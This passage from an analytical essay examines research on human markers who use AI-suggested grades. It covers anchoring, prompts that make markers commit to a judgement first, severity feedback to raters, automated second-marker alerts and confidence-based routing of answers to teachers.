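A Brussels experiment shows that agreement can rise without clear evidence of accuracy. For *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) had six experienced graders mark answers to university mathematics questions. Two graders marked the same 30 answers to each of six questions, with and without GPT-5.1's score and reasons. The AI reduced marking time by about 23 per cent, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 41 per cent.

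The researchers report that agreement with AI assistance was comparable to manual marking and sometimes closer. But they compare agreement between two graders who worked separately to agreement between graders and an AI whose score the graders had seen. In the manual condition, which is more informative, graders differed from GPT-5.1 by a median of one point out of ten, about as much as they differed from each other. That suggests the AI was roughly as good as another grader on these short, closely specified questions.

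Once graders could see the AI's score, the median difference between their scores and the AI's fell, but the mean difference barely changed. About 3 per cent of the differences were larger than any between two human graders. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attribute this pattern to anchoring. It could also mean that graders accepted the scores they found reasonable and made large changes to the bad ones, as human review is supposed to work. We can't tell which explanation is right without an independent benchmark for those answers.

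The AI marked each answer five times, and the software suggested the highest score to graders so as not to disadvantage students. If repeated scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of five averages about 1.2 points above their mean. Graders with a w of 0.5 would then raise students' marks by about 0.6 of a point. The tests were worth at most one bonus point on a 20-point exam, so the generous scoring did little harm, but it would matter more in an exam with a pass mark.

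None of these three studies measured the accuracy of a panel's combined marks. An experiment in cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), measured both individual and group accuracy. It also calculated how accurate each group would have been if its members had erred independently. The group's shortfall from that figure is the accuracy it lost to shared errors.

| AI assistance | Average individual accuracy | Group accuracy | Group accuracy if errors were independent |
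|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 0.821 | 0.874 |
| On the first half of the cases | 0.877 | 0.932 | 0.958 |
| During training | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.919 |

Both groups with AI did better than the group without it, individually and collectively. The shortfall was 0.053 without AI, so people shared errors even when they had no AI to copy. It was 0.026 for the group that had AI on the first half of the cases and 0.058 for the group that had it during training, so AI assistance doesn't always make people's errors more alike. But the group with the smallest shortfall finished its cases without AI, whereas markers usually see the AI's suggestion for every piece of work they mark.

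### A trial with 3,000 teachers

The trial registered as *Teacher Biases and AI* should provide the most direct evidence on whether AI reduces the spread of teachers' marks. Its plan assigns 3,000 teachers at random to mark one authentic handwritten script:

- 1,000 without AI
- 1,000 with an ordinary chatbot
- 500 with a chatbot trained to give fair guidance
- 500 with a chatbot trained to give harsh guidance

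The trial's main outcomes include the average mark and the variability between teachers. It was due to run from 23 January to 10 July 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

The harsh chatbot makes the trial a good test of the weighted-average model. If all teachers give the AI similar weight, harsh guidance should narrow the spread about as much as fair guidance does, but also lower the average mark. If some teachers follow the harsh chatbot and others reject it, the spread could grow. Comparing the unaided teachers with the 500 who have the harsh chatbot would probably reveal a difference in spread of about a tenth, so the trial is large enough to detect either result.

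The trial puts different students' names on the same script at random, so it can measure whether the name affects teachers' marks. AI might reduce any such bias. If teachers gave one name two marks more than another, and the AI ignored names, a w of 0.5 would halve the difference. If the AI shared the teachers' bias, the difference would remain.

Each teacher marks only one script, so the trial can't show whether AI narrows the gap between good and weak students' marks. It also can't separate a chatbot's general severity from its error on that script.

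### What an institution needs to measure

A university or exam board cannot tell from its final marks alone whether AI has reduced error or only shifted it. The measurements below all come from a random sample of scripts.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Markers' own error (V) | Two people mark each script blind. V is half the average squared difference between their marks. |
| The AI's error (S) | Compare the AI's marks with one set of blind marks. S is the average squared difference minus V, and the average difference shows the AI's bias. |
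| Weight on the AI (w) | Record markers' own marks before they see the suggestion. Have another group mark twice without AI, to allow for ordinary changes of mind. |
| Accuracy with AI | Compare assisted marks with the average of blind marks by other people, first for individual markers and then for a panel's average. |
| Spread between students | Check whether students who are ten marks apart on the blind average are closer together in assisted marks than in other blind marks. |
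| Effects on groups | Repeat the comparison for groups such as students writing in a second language. |

In the main example, the average squared difference between two blind markers' marks would be 100, so V is half of that, or 50. The average squared difference between the AI's mark and a blind marker's would be 95, so S is 95 − 50 = 45.

If AI has reduced error, the average of several assisted marks will be closer to the benchmark than the average of the same number of unassisted marks. If it has shifted the error, individual markers may still be more accurate, but their average will be no closer to the benchmark, and may be further from it.

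Detecting a shift directly can take a very large sample. If the benchmark is the average of five blind marks, a department would need about 100 scripts for an 80 per cent chance of confirming the main example's improvement for a single marker, from 50 to 23.75. It would need about 4,000 for the same chance of confirming the small loss for a panel of four, from 12.5 to 14.4. Most departments would do better to estimate V, S and w separately and put them into the formula.

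Exam boards can also use generalisability theory, which Meadows and Billington describe as a method for separating several sources of measurement error at once. It works best when every marker marks every script, which is rarely practical in a large exam. A board could still have every marker mark the same small sample of scripts, randomly assigning markers to work with or without AI.

Blind marks can't reveal an error that every marker makes. If all the teachers in a department overrate fluent writing and the AI does too, the benchmark will contain the same mistake. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who define student engagement as raising hands. They could agree perfectly and still miss every quiet student who is paying attention. The paper therefore recommends also checking whether ratings predict the outcome they are meant to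 predict. A university could test whether assisted or unassisted coursework marks better predict later performance, such as results on a supervised practical task.

Thomas and colleagues also argue that some disagreement reflects equally defensible views of good teaching and shouldn't count as error. The same may be true of disagreement about essays. If so, V includes legitimate differences of opinion as well as mistakes, and an AI that halves disagreement removes some of both.

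## Prompts that make markers judge before they accept

A school can try to protect its markers' judgement with a feedback prompt, such as a box where teachers enter their own mark before they see the AI's. Some prompts only make markers follow the AI less, which helps if they were following it too much. A better prompt would help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues built a model around this distinction and concluded that people are poor at telling good AI advice from bad and, overall, rely on it too little. If this is also true of markers, a prompt that only makes them more cautious could lower accuracy.

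Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than marking:

| Prompt | What it should change | Where researchers have tried it | Cost to the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter your own mark first | The marker judges the work before seeing the AI's mark | Essay marking, teaching videos, meal choices | A full reading of the work |
| Wait for the suggestion | The marker forms a view in the meantime | Meal choices | 30 seconds per item |
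| Name the AI's assumptions | The marker examines the basis of the suggestion | AI-written drafts | At least one question per draft |
| Correct what you reject | The marker works out the right answer | Emissions figures | Finding and typing the value |
| Read an explanation | The marker checks the AI's reasons against the work | Praise for students, meal choices | About five seconds per line of praise |
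| Compare two suggestions | The marker weighs alternatives | Test questions | Two explanations to read |
| Read a warning | The marker trusts the AI less | Meal choices, teaching videos | A few seconds |

### Entering a mark first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting an answer.

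| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals (%) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong (%) | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice (%) | – | 64 | 48 |

Holding the suggestion back recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions, but accuracy over all the meals barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people did about five points worse on the meals the AI got right. They became somewhat more discerning, rejecting a much larger share of the wrong suggestions than of the right ones. But there were three times as many right suggestions, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

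The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. For a teacher with 90 scripts, the waits would add 45 minutes unless they ran while the teacher was reading. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked the AI's help most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A staff survey could therefore favour the design that protects least against AI errors.

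Entering a mark first also lets a school measure how much the AI's suggestion changes it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this influence can't be measured when the first judgement and the AI's advice are the same. It is less clear that committing to a mark prevents anchoring, since the suggestion can still affect the final mark. The trainee teachers studied by Xiao and colleagues and the pathologists all gave their own answers first, and the AI's answers still seemed to influence them. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither can show whether answering first reduced that influence.

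The pull was weaker in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone, from 1 to 5 on ten aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with scores that were wrong by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these. Participants changed 17 per cent of their scores where the AI was right and 21 per cent where it had a planted error. Where the researchers hadn't altered the AI's score, the standard deviation between participants fell from 0.98 to 0.85, which corresponds to a w of about 0.13 in the weighted-average model.

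This restraint can't safely be credited to committing first. The changes on items where the AI was right, about 163 in total, all fell on 15 of the 80 items (an item is one aspect of one video), so roughly nine in ten of the experts' scores on those 15 must have changed. Experts working independently would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so something other than individual judgement may have determined which items they revised.

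It is also unclear from the study how often the planted errors misled experts. Dong and colleagues report that 17 per cent of the revised scores on those items moved towards the wrong score and away from the benchmark, which would be about 11 of 312 scores. But they compare this figure with the rate of helpful changes, which is a share of all scores, revised or not. If the 17 per cent is also a share of all scores, the errors misled experts about 53 times, which would be most of their revisions on those items.

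The experts often noticed a planted error without changing their own score. When they were asked how far they agreed with each AI score, they disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and only 10 per cent of the correct scores. A marking tool could ask the same question and send the script to a second person whenever the marker disagrees with the AI, even if the marker's final mark matches the AI's.

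A direct test of anchoring would randomly assign markers to see the AI's mark before or after entering their own, and vary the AI's mark for the same essay. Suppose AI marks of 54 and 70 lead to final marks eight points apart when markers see the AI's mark first. If the final marks are only four points apart when markers enter their own mark first, doing so has halved the AI's influence. If they are still eight points apart, entering a mark first has only shown how the AI's mark changes markers' judgments, without reducing its influence. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation after making their own decision, which suggests that deciding first offers some protection, at least outside marking.

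Entering a mark before seeing the AI's could also make markers too stubborn, since they may want to defend their first judgment. A hurried teacher might defeat the prompt by typing 60 for every essay just to see the AI's mark. Schools could detect this by checking whether the first marks vary as much as blind marks do.

Even if committing to a first mark doesn't reduce the AI's influence on the final one, an honest first mark is still worth having because the school can use it instead of the final mark. The school can average it with the AI's mark, or ask a second person to mark the script when the two are far apart. Berger and colleagues found that their version of the second procedure, in which another person settles disagreements, also beat AI advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip. That comparison covered more than 50,000 human choices.

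### Giving a reason

Asking markers to justify a mark should make them look at the work again, provided they can't copy the AI's reasons. A related prompt asks them to examine the AI's reasoning. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

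Before giving their final feedback, one group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group missed the smallest share of the planted errors and the what-if group the largest, a significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But no group differed significantly from the control group in the share of errors it missed, the share of sound work it rejected or its overall accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the study demonstrated a reduction only relative to the what-if prompt, not relative to no prompt.

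People in the assumptions group were also more likely than the control group to change their rating of how ready the draft was (p = 0.03). This difference was not significant in a second analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks.

For accuracy, the second analysis contradicts the first. It puts the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback at 0.45 times the control group's (p = 0.002), which would mean the prompt made feedback less accurate. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. The second analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups, and it shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw figures show them doing worse. If the model was predicting inaccurate feedback instead, the assumptions group's odds of being accurate were about 2.2 times the control group's, and the study would be good evidence for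 the prompt. As published, the study doesn't show whether the prompt is better than no prompt.

The prompts didn't significantly change people's reported workload (p = 0.39). People rated the two prompts together as most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

The equivalent in marking would be to ask markers what assumptions about an answer lie behind the AI's mark. The AI that marked students down for proofs unlike the instructor's solution in effect accepted only one method. A teaching assistant who had to name that assumption would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this on student work. The meal experiment did not test the idea either. None of its three forcing designs asked people why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment that way.

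### Correcting the suggestion

Some software lets a marker reject a suggested mark with one click, and some also requires the marker to enter the correct mark. This requirement should make the marker work out the correct mark, but it also makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this requirement in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's extractions from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten figures, of which the first three were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were incorrect. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Separately, half could win a £0.75 bonus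 by finishing among the most accurate 10 per cent.

People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures overall, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The abstract stresses the missed errors, but the requirement did not measurably reduce overall accuracy.

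Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a consistent difference. The lack of effect from the figures is surprising, because people often lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have already held firm views about AI, or may have judged each figure on its own.

The first explanation has some support. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better checkers.

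The advantage of scepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60 per cent and wrongly rejects 10 per cent. When four figures in seven are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptic is right 80 per cent of the time and the enthusiast 73 per cent. When only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the enthusiast is right 87 per cent. A requirement that discourages people from rejecting figures will therefore do more good as the AI improves, though it will also leave more of the remaining errors in place.

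Prompts could not help people catch every error. People caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as mixed-up digits, but only 31 per cent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A teaching assistant who doesn't know why almond milk and oat milk are substitutes will have the same trouble marking an economics essay, however often the software prompts them to check it.

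Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. An exam board could let markers flag a suggested mark with one click and then send the script to a colleague. A school with one teacher per class could instead require the teacher to type the mark whether or not it matches the AI's, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing.

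### Explanations and second suggestions

An explanation should let the marker check the AI's reasons against the work, but the tutors in the Carnegie Mellon experiment followed more wrong verdicts when the verdicts came with written reasons. A trial registered by Goulas and colleagues should show whether the same happens in marking. The plan was to recruit about 1,500 schoolteachers to grade short examples of student work in a nine-minute survey, with one of three kinds of help:

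- no AI
- a grade suggested by AI
- the same grade with some context about the task and rubric and a one-sentence reason

For some examples, the researchers vary whether the AI's grade is right, so they can see whether an explanation helps teachers reject wrong grades or just makes them accept more grades, right or wrong. They also planned to measure workload and how much teachers' grades differ from one another. Unlike the team's earlier experiment, the trial has an unaided group, but it can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the added context. It was due to finish in January 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

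Showing people two possible answers should discourage them from assuming either is correct. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, which ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deception. Volunteers recruited online saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 questions in the final test, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7 per cent.

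People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.213, not significant). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of over-reliance. But the smaller gain's p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −3 to 14 points, so two answers may have helped somewhat even when the model was wrong. If the true gains were equal and the estimates independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

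No group saw a single answer, so the experiment can't show that two are better than one. Participants also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. A marking tool that offered 54 and 62 for an essay could randomise their order. The two marks might still create a new anchor, because a teacher may settle on 58 without considering whether the essay deserves 70.

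### Warnings, training and accountability

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is the easiest prompt to add, but there is little reason to expect it to help much, since a warning did little against the contrast effect. All the experts who scored teaching videos were told to "verify, don't copy", so we can't tell from that study whether the warning made a difference.

Markers learn more from a warning about a particular suggestion. In one version of the meal experiment, people saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but they did no better than with the explanation alone. Such a warning might be more useful in marking if it reliably picked out essays that people mark better than the AI does. On the essays that Xiao and colleagues' AI scored with low confidence, people agreed more closely with the official marks than the AI's detailed scoring module did. Weighted kappa was 0.68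 for experienced teachers, 0.57 for trainees and 0.55 for the module.

Training is a common proposal. EducationHQ reports Megalokonomou's concern that teachers defer to AI without questioning it enough, and the researchers behind the Greek experiment recommend training, though their experiment didn't test it. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that prompts at the moment of diagnosis improve accuracy more than teaching doctors about biases beforehand, which suggests that a short course on AI wouldn't be enough by itself.

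The content of the training probably matters too. Ghosh and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with generative AI were less likely to revise their view of its drafts. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who rated their technological literacy highly. Neither result shows that familiarity causes deference, but a course that mainly makes teachers comfortable with AI might not make them better at finding its mistakes. Practice on scripts where some AI suggestions are correct and others contain planted errors would be closer to the skill they need. It would also show whether trained teachers had become more discerning or had just started rejecting everything.

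In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who also ran the flight-simulator experiment, reported that people made fewer errors of omission and commission with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They tested this in simulated flight, where an instrument reading can show whether a decision was right. To hold markers accountable in the same way, an exam board needs a benchmark, such as scripts that senior examiners have already marked blind.

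Making markers answerable for how often they follow the AI could make their marking worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) compares workers whose reliance on AI recommendations was visible to a human resources evaluator with workers whose reliance was hidden, and treats concern about one's image as an obstacle to using AI. A teacher whose head of department monitors override rates could change correct marks to look independent. The English rule that teachers keep final responsibility for AI-assisted marks doesn't solve this problem unless someone checks a sample of those marks against independent ones.

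## Feedback that tells markers how their marks compare

Some feedback reaches markers only after they have given a mark, such as a report on how severely they mark, the result of a hidden check or an alert that an AI gave a different mark. Unlike a prompt to enter a mark before seeing the AI's, much of this feedback comes too late to affect the current script and is meant to change how the person marks the next one. Its value depends on the standard of comparison, because comparing a marker with colleagues or an AI can spread errors as well as correct them.

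### Reports on severity

If one teacher's marks average 54 and the department's average 60, the teacher may be harsh or may have weaker students. Language-testing researchers often separate the two with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates several influences on a score at once:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = student's ability − marker's severity − task's difficulty − difficulty of the step up to k

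The model needs some overlap, such as scripts that several people have marked, to put all the markers on one scale. It then predicts the score each marker should give each student. Researchers call large departures from those predictions misfit, which is a rough measure of how inconsistent a marker is with their own marking. A marker who is always four marks harsh fits the model well, but one who is harsh on some scripts and generous on others for no visible reason doesn't.

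Feedback to markers can be simple. *Rater Feedback* (Sundqvist and Sandlund, 2024) provides a feedback letter that shows markers their own average next to the group's, with a chart ordering everyone from the most severe to the most lenient. A marker whose average is four marks below the group's can aim to give about four more in future. Comparing two markers only with each other works less well. If two teachers learn that they are eight marks apart and each adjusts by eight, they will still be eight marks apart, but the stricter one will now be the more lenient.

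The group can also be wrong. Suppose nine of ten teachers see AI marks that are six too low and give them a weight (w) of 0.5, so their own marks end up three too low. The tenth teacher marks without seeing the AI marks and is right on average. A severity report will correctly show the tenth teacher as three marks more lenient than the others. If that teacher adjusts to match them, agreement improves, but all ten teachers now mark too low.

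### Whether raters change

Wigglesworth (1993), in *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, gave raters of a spoken language test a more detailed report. The test had a direct version, with a live interviewer, and a semi-direct version, with recorded questions. After a trial, each rater received an analysis of their bias towards either version and on particular criteria, then rated another round. A smaller bias in that round wouldn't prove that the report had worked, because the largest biases in a first analysis are partly due to chance and tend to shrink when measured again, even without feedback.

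In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen (2022) randomly assigned 93 new raters to receive no feedback report, one report or two. They write that raters who received one or two reports were less severe or lenient than those who received none, and that raters who received two showed less misfit than those who received one.

Some of the change lasted. Raters who received two reports kept their improvement in severity, while those who received one kept their improvement in misfit. There is no obvious reason why a second report should help one improvement last and not the other. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 31 raters, so chance is a plausible explanation.

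The effect on misfit matters more than the effect on severity, which an exam board can correct by adjusting the marks.

Other studies have had mixed results. Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017) compared personalised with general feedback for online raters of an English test used in applications for Canadian citizenship. Raters could compare their scores with those of experts. The feedback was effective, but its effects weren't uniformly stable. Elder and colleagues (2005) reported positive results after adding individual feedback to rater training, but Knoch's longitudinal study (2011) found little sign that such feedback changed raters' behaviour.

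Retraining, which usually combines practice with discussion of the standard, has had similar results. Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman (2016), in *An evaluation of an online rater training program*, describe a 2007 study in which eight raters marked scripts before and after online retraining and improved little, though those who liked the programme improved more. In *Re-training writing raters online*, 16 raters retrained online and 16 face to face, and all marked the same 70 scripts before and after. Both groups came closer together in severity. They remained self-consistent, but they had been so before retraining, which left little room to improve. Because every rater retrained, the study can't show how much they would have converged just by marking the same scripts twice.

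### Check scripts hidden in the queue

Boards insert pre-marked check scripts into examiners' on-screen work, and the software compares the examiner's mark on each one with the definitive mark. If the differences are too large, a senior examiner can explain the standard again, or the board can stop the examiner and have others re-mark the work.

A single check script is weak evidence of a marker's severity. The marker in the earlier example makes random errors with a variance of 50, which is a standard deviation of about seven marks. Even if this marker were neither harsh nor lenient on average, their mark would differ from the definitive mark by more than six on about four scripts in ten. Recognising that a marker is four marks too harsh takes an average over about 12 check scripts, which reduces the standard deviation of the random error to about two marks. A marker who adjusted by the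 full difference after every message would be correcting for chance errors and would become less consistent.

An explanation can be useful after just one script. If an examiner has missed a valid alternative method, pointing this out will help them mark the next student who uses it. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, argues that people need frequent feedback to acquire a skill, but that raters rarely get any straight after scoring because it takes too much work to produce. Attali proposes automatically designating some of the responses in the queue for feedback.

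ETS, the American testing organisation that published Attali's report, also surveyed 36 raters by telephone for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*. The surveys covered feedback in training, during live scoring and on the raters' own performance. Such surveys can show whether raters understand and welcome the feedback, but judging whether it works requires looking at their later marks.

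A board whose markers use AI could also use check scripts to measure how much they defer to its suggestions. The board would show some markers a suggested mark that it knows to be wrong and show others no suggestion.

### Alerts from an automatic second marker

The idea of flagging an essay when a machine's mark differs too much from a person's is older than language models. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes its use in the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. A person scored each essay, and ETS's e-rater software scored it as a check. If the two scores differed widely, another person scored the essay, and only human scores counted towards the result.

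Using software only to check human marks limits the harm from its mistakes. An earlier version of e-rater gave the highest possible score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest. A mistake like that would then lead to one extra reading. In the TOEFL, the automatic score counted towards the result, so an error too small to trigger another reading could affect a student's result.

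The size of gap that triggers an alert matters a great deal. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, propose GPT models as a "second grader" after testing them on 70 handwritten exams. They suggest reassessing exams that fall outside the limits of agreement:

limits = average difference between AI and human marks ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

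About 95 per cent of differences should fall within these limits, so the rule will flag three or four exams in 70 whether the AI marks well or badly, because a poor AI widens the limits. The limits are also centred on the average difference, so a teacher who is ten marks too harsh on every exam will get no more alerts than one who isn't. The rule can pick out unusual scripts, but a board needs check scripts to detect consistent harshness. Basing the limits on how far two markers normally differ when marking blind would at least stop a poor AI from widening them.

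An AI can be good enough to act as a second marker. In *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,600 exam answers from 16 university courses and compared new marks with the official ones. Their specially trained model had a median error 44 per cent smaller than that of qualified people who re-marked the answers without seeing the official marks. But they had trained the model on other official marks from the same university, so it could match the university's standard without being able to reveal a mistake that the university's markers habitually make. Zhang says essay-scoring software can likewise inherit the biases of the human marks it learns from.

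### Why the first mark must be blind

Suppose a teacher makes pass-or-fail decisions on 75 scripts, and the AI is wrong on 15 of them. A blind marker who errs independently 20 per cent of the time will repeat about three of the AI's errors. The marker will disagree with the AI on the other 12, and each disagreement will raise an alert. If the marker sees the AI's decision first and adopts it on nine of the 15, only six will raise an alert.

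The marker's own errors follow the same pattern. On the 60 scripts the AI gets right, the blind marker gets 12 wrong, and all 12 raise an alert. Suppose again that seeing the AI's decision halves the disagreements, from 12 to six.

| | Marker works blind | Marker sees the AI's decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 15 | 15 |
| AI errors that raise an alert | 12 | 6 |
| Marker errors that raise an alert | 12 | 6 |
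| Scripts to review | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions after a perfect review | 3 | 9 |

The two methods are equally accurate before the review, so a school that compared only first marks would see no reason to prefer blind marking. After the review, sighted marking leaves three times as many errors as blind marking. It also leads to half as many reviews, which a school could mistake for progress if it judged the system by the number of alerts.

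The same thing happens with marks on a scale. If a blind marker and the AI differ by 12 marks and the limit is eight, the script triggers an alert. With a w of 0.5, the gap is six marks, so there is no alert and nobody looks at the script again.

The figure of 12 alerts for AI errors is optimistic, because people and AI tend to struggle with the same work. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, tutors working alone were wrong on about half of the items that the AI got wrong. At that rate, even a blind marker would disagree with the AI on only seven or eight of its 15 errors. The number could be higher with more than two possible grades, since the marker and the AI might both be wrong but give different grades.

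### What a review did to one exam

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* describes a review of this kind after an exam worth 20 marks. In April 2026, a computer graphics lecturer at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia marked 35 students' handwritten papers without seeing any AI marks. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked them using the same answer key. On 20 of the papers, 116 of 440 item marks differed by half a mark or more, and the lecturer checked these against the marking scheme.

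The review led to a decision on 19 of the 116 differences:

- The lecturer raised eight human marks to match Claude's.
- Three human marks, all for one drawing, changed for reasons unrelated to Claude's marks.
- Seven of Claude's marks gave way to the lecturer's, mostly because Claude had credited keywords without checking that the student understood them.
- One human mark stood after Claude had given too much.

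The other 97 differences did not change. The lecturer therefore adopted Claude's mark in only 7 per cent of the disagreements and overrode it almost as often, which is hardly automation bias. Some of the eight raised marks may have corrected real mistakes, but nobody else marked the papers, so there is no independent way to tell.

The review makes Claude look more accurate in the published results than it was on its first attempt, because all the main statistics use the revised marks. These include the correlation of 0.97 with the lecturer and Claude's average lead of 0.68 marks per paper. Thirteen of the changes clearly closed gaps of at least half a mark where Claude had given more than the lecturer. Together they reduced Claude's average lead by at least 0.3 marks per paper. On the other 15 papers, where the lecturer changed nothing, Claude's average lead was 1.18 marks. With so few papers,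 part of this difference may be chance, but the marks from before the review are a better measure of how well an AI marks.

### How alerts pull marks towards the AI

When reviewers look only at disagreements, a human mark can be moved towards the AI's, but nothing prompts anyone to move it away. If the marker and the AI both give 58 to an essay that deserves 66, there is no alert and the 58 stands.

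A biased AI also produces more alerts in the direction of its bias. In the main example, blind markers are right on average and the AI marks three too low, with random errors on both sides. If a gap of more than ten marks triggers an alert, about 31 scripts in 100 will raise one. The AI's mark will be the lower one on about 23 of these and the higher one on only eight. A reviewer who sets each flagged mark halfway between the two will lower the average across all scripts by about 1.2 marks, nearly 40 per cent of the AI's bias. Many individual marks will still become more accurate, because a large gap often means that the marker made a large error.

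Markers may also learn to avoid alerts. In the Cambridge-led study, the AI marked the average first about 12 marks lower than human markers did, but essays in the high 60s only about four marks lower. If alerts appeared when the two marks differed by more than ten, a typical first would trigger one but a typical 67 wouldn't. Markers who wanted fewer interruptions, or whose head of department counted their alerts, could reduce the number by giving fewer firsts. Their marks would then bunch in the middle like the AI's, even though they had never seen an AI mark before giving their own.

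A board can reduce this pull in three ways. It can measure the AI's average difference from blind marks and subtract it before checking for gaps, which would make the alerts in the example symmetrical. It can send the script to another person who sees neither mark. It can also review a random sample of the scripts that raised no alert, because shared errors remain there. In the Saudi exam, 324 of the 440 item marks fell below the half-mark limit, so the review didn't cover them.

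### Sending only doubtful answers to a teacher

Routing sends a person only the answers the AI is unsure about, so the AI's confidence estimate has to replace the independent human mark.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027), in *CHiLLER*, tested such a system on short answers from a master's course in data mining at Stockholm University. The model calculates the probability of each possible mark, suggests the most likely one and uses its probability as the confidence. The researchers first use teacher-marked answers to adjust the probabilities, so that marks given with 70 per cent confidence should be right about 70 per cent of the time. Answers with confidence below a chosen threshold go to the teacher.

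In a replay of a 2025 exam, with 180 answers that the model hadn't learned from, it was at least two marks out on 12. The threshold controls how many of these large errors the teacher sees:

| Confidence threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Accepted marks that were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 of 12 | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 29 (16.1%) | 9 of 12 | 82.1% |
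| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 of 12 | 86.6% |

At the 0.50 threshold the researchers chose in advance, the teacher reviews 16.1 per cent of the answers and sees nine of the 12 large errors (75 per cent). Picking the same number of answers at random would find about two. With only 12 large errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. Further errors take more reviewing to find. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 24 answers to the teacher's pile and finds two more large errors.

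Routing only 16.1 per cent of the remaining answers to the teacher saves less work than that figure suggests. The exam had 976 answers, and the researchers used 796 of them, with the teacher's marks, to train and adjust the model. Including the 29 routed answers, the teacher would mark 825 and save 151, or about 15 per cent of the work. The saving might be greater in a much larger class if 796 training answers were still enough. Skipping the training and adjustment on the new exam would be risky, because a model adjusted on earlier years' exams was overconfident on the new one.

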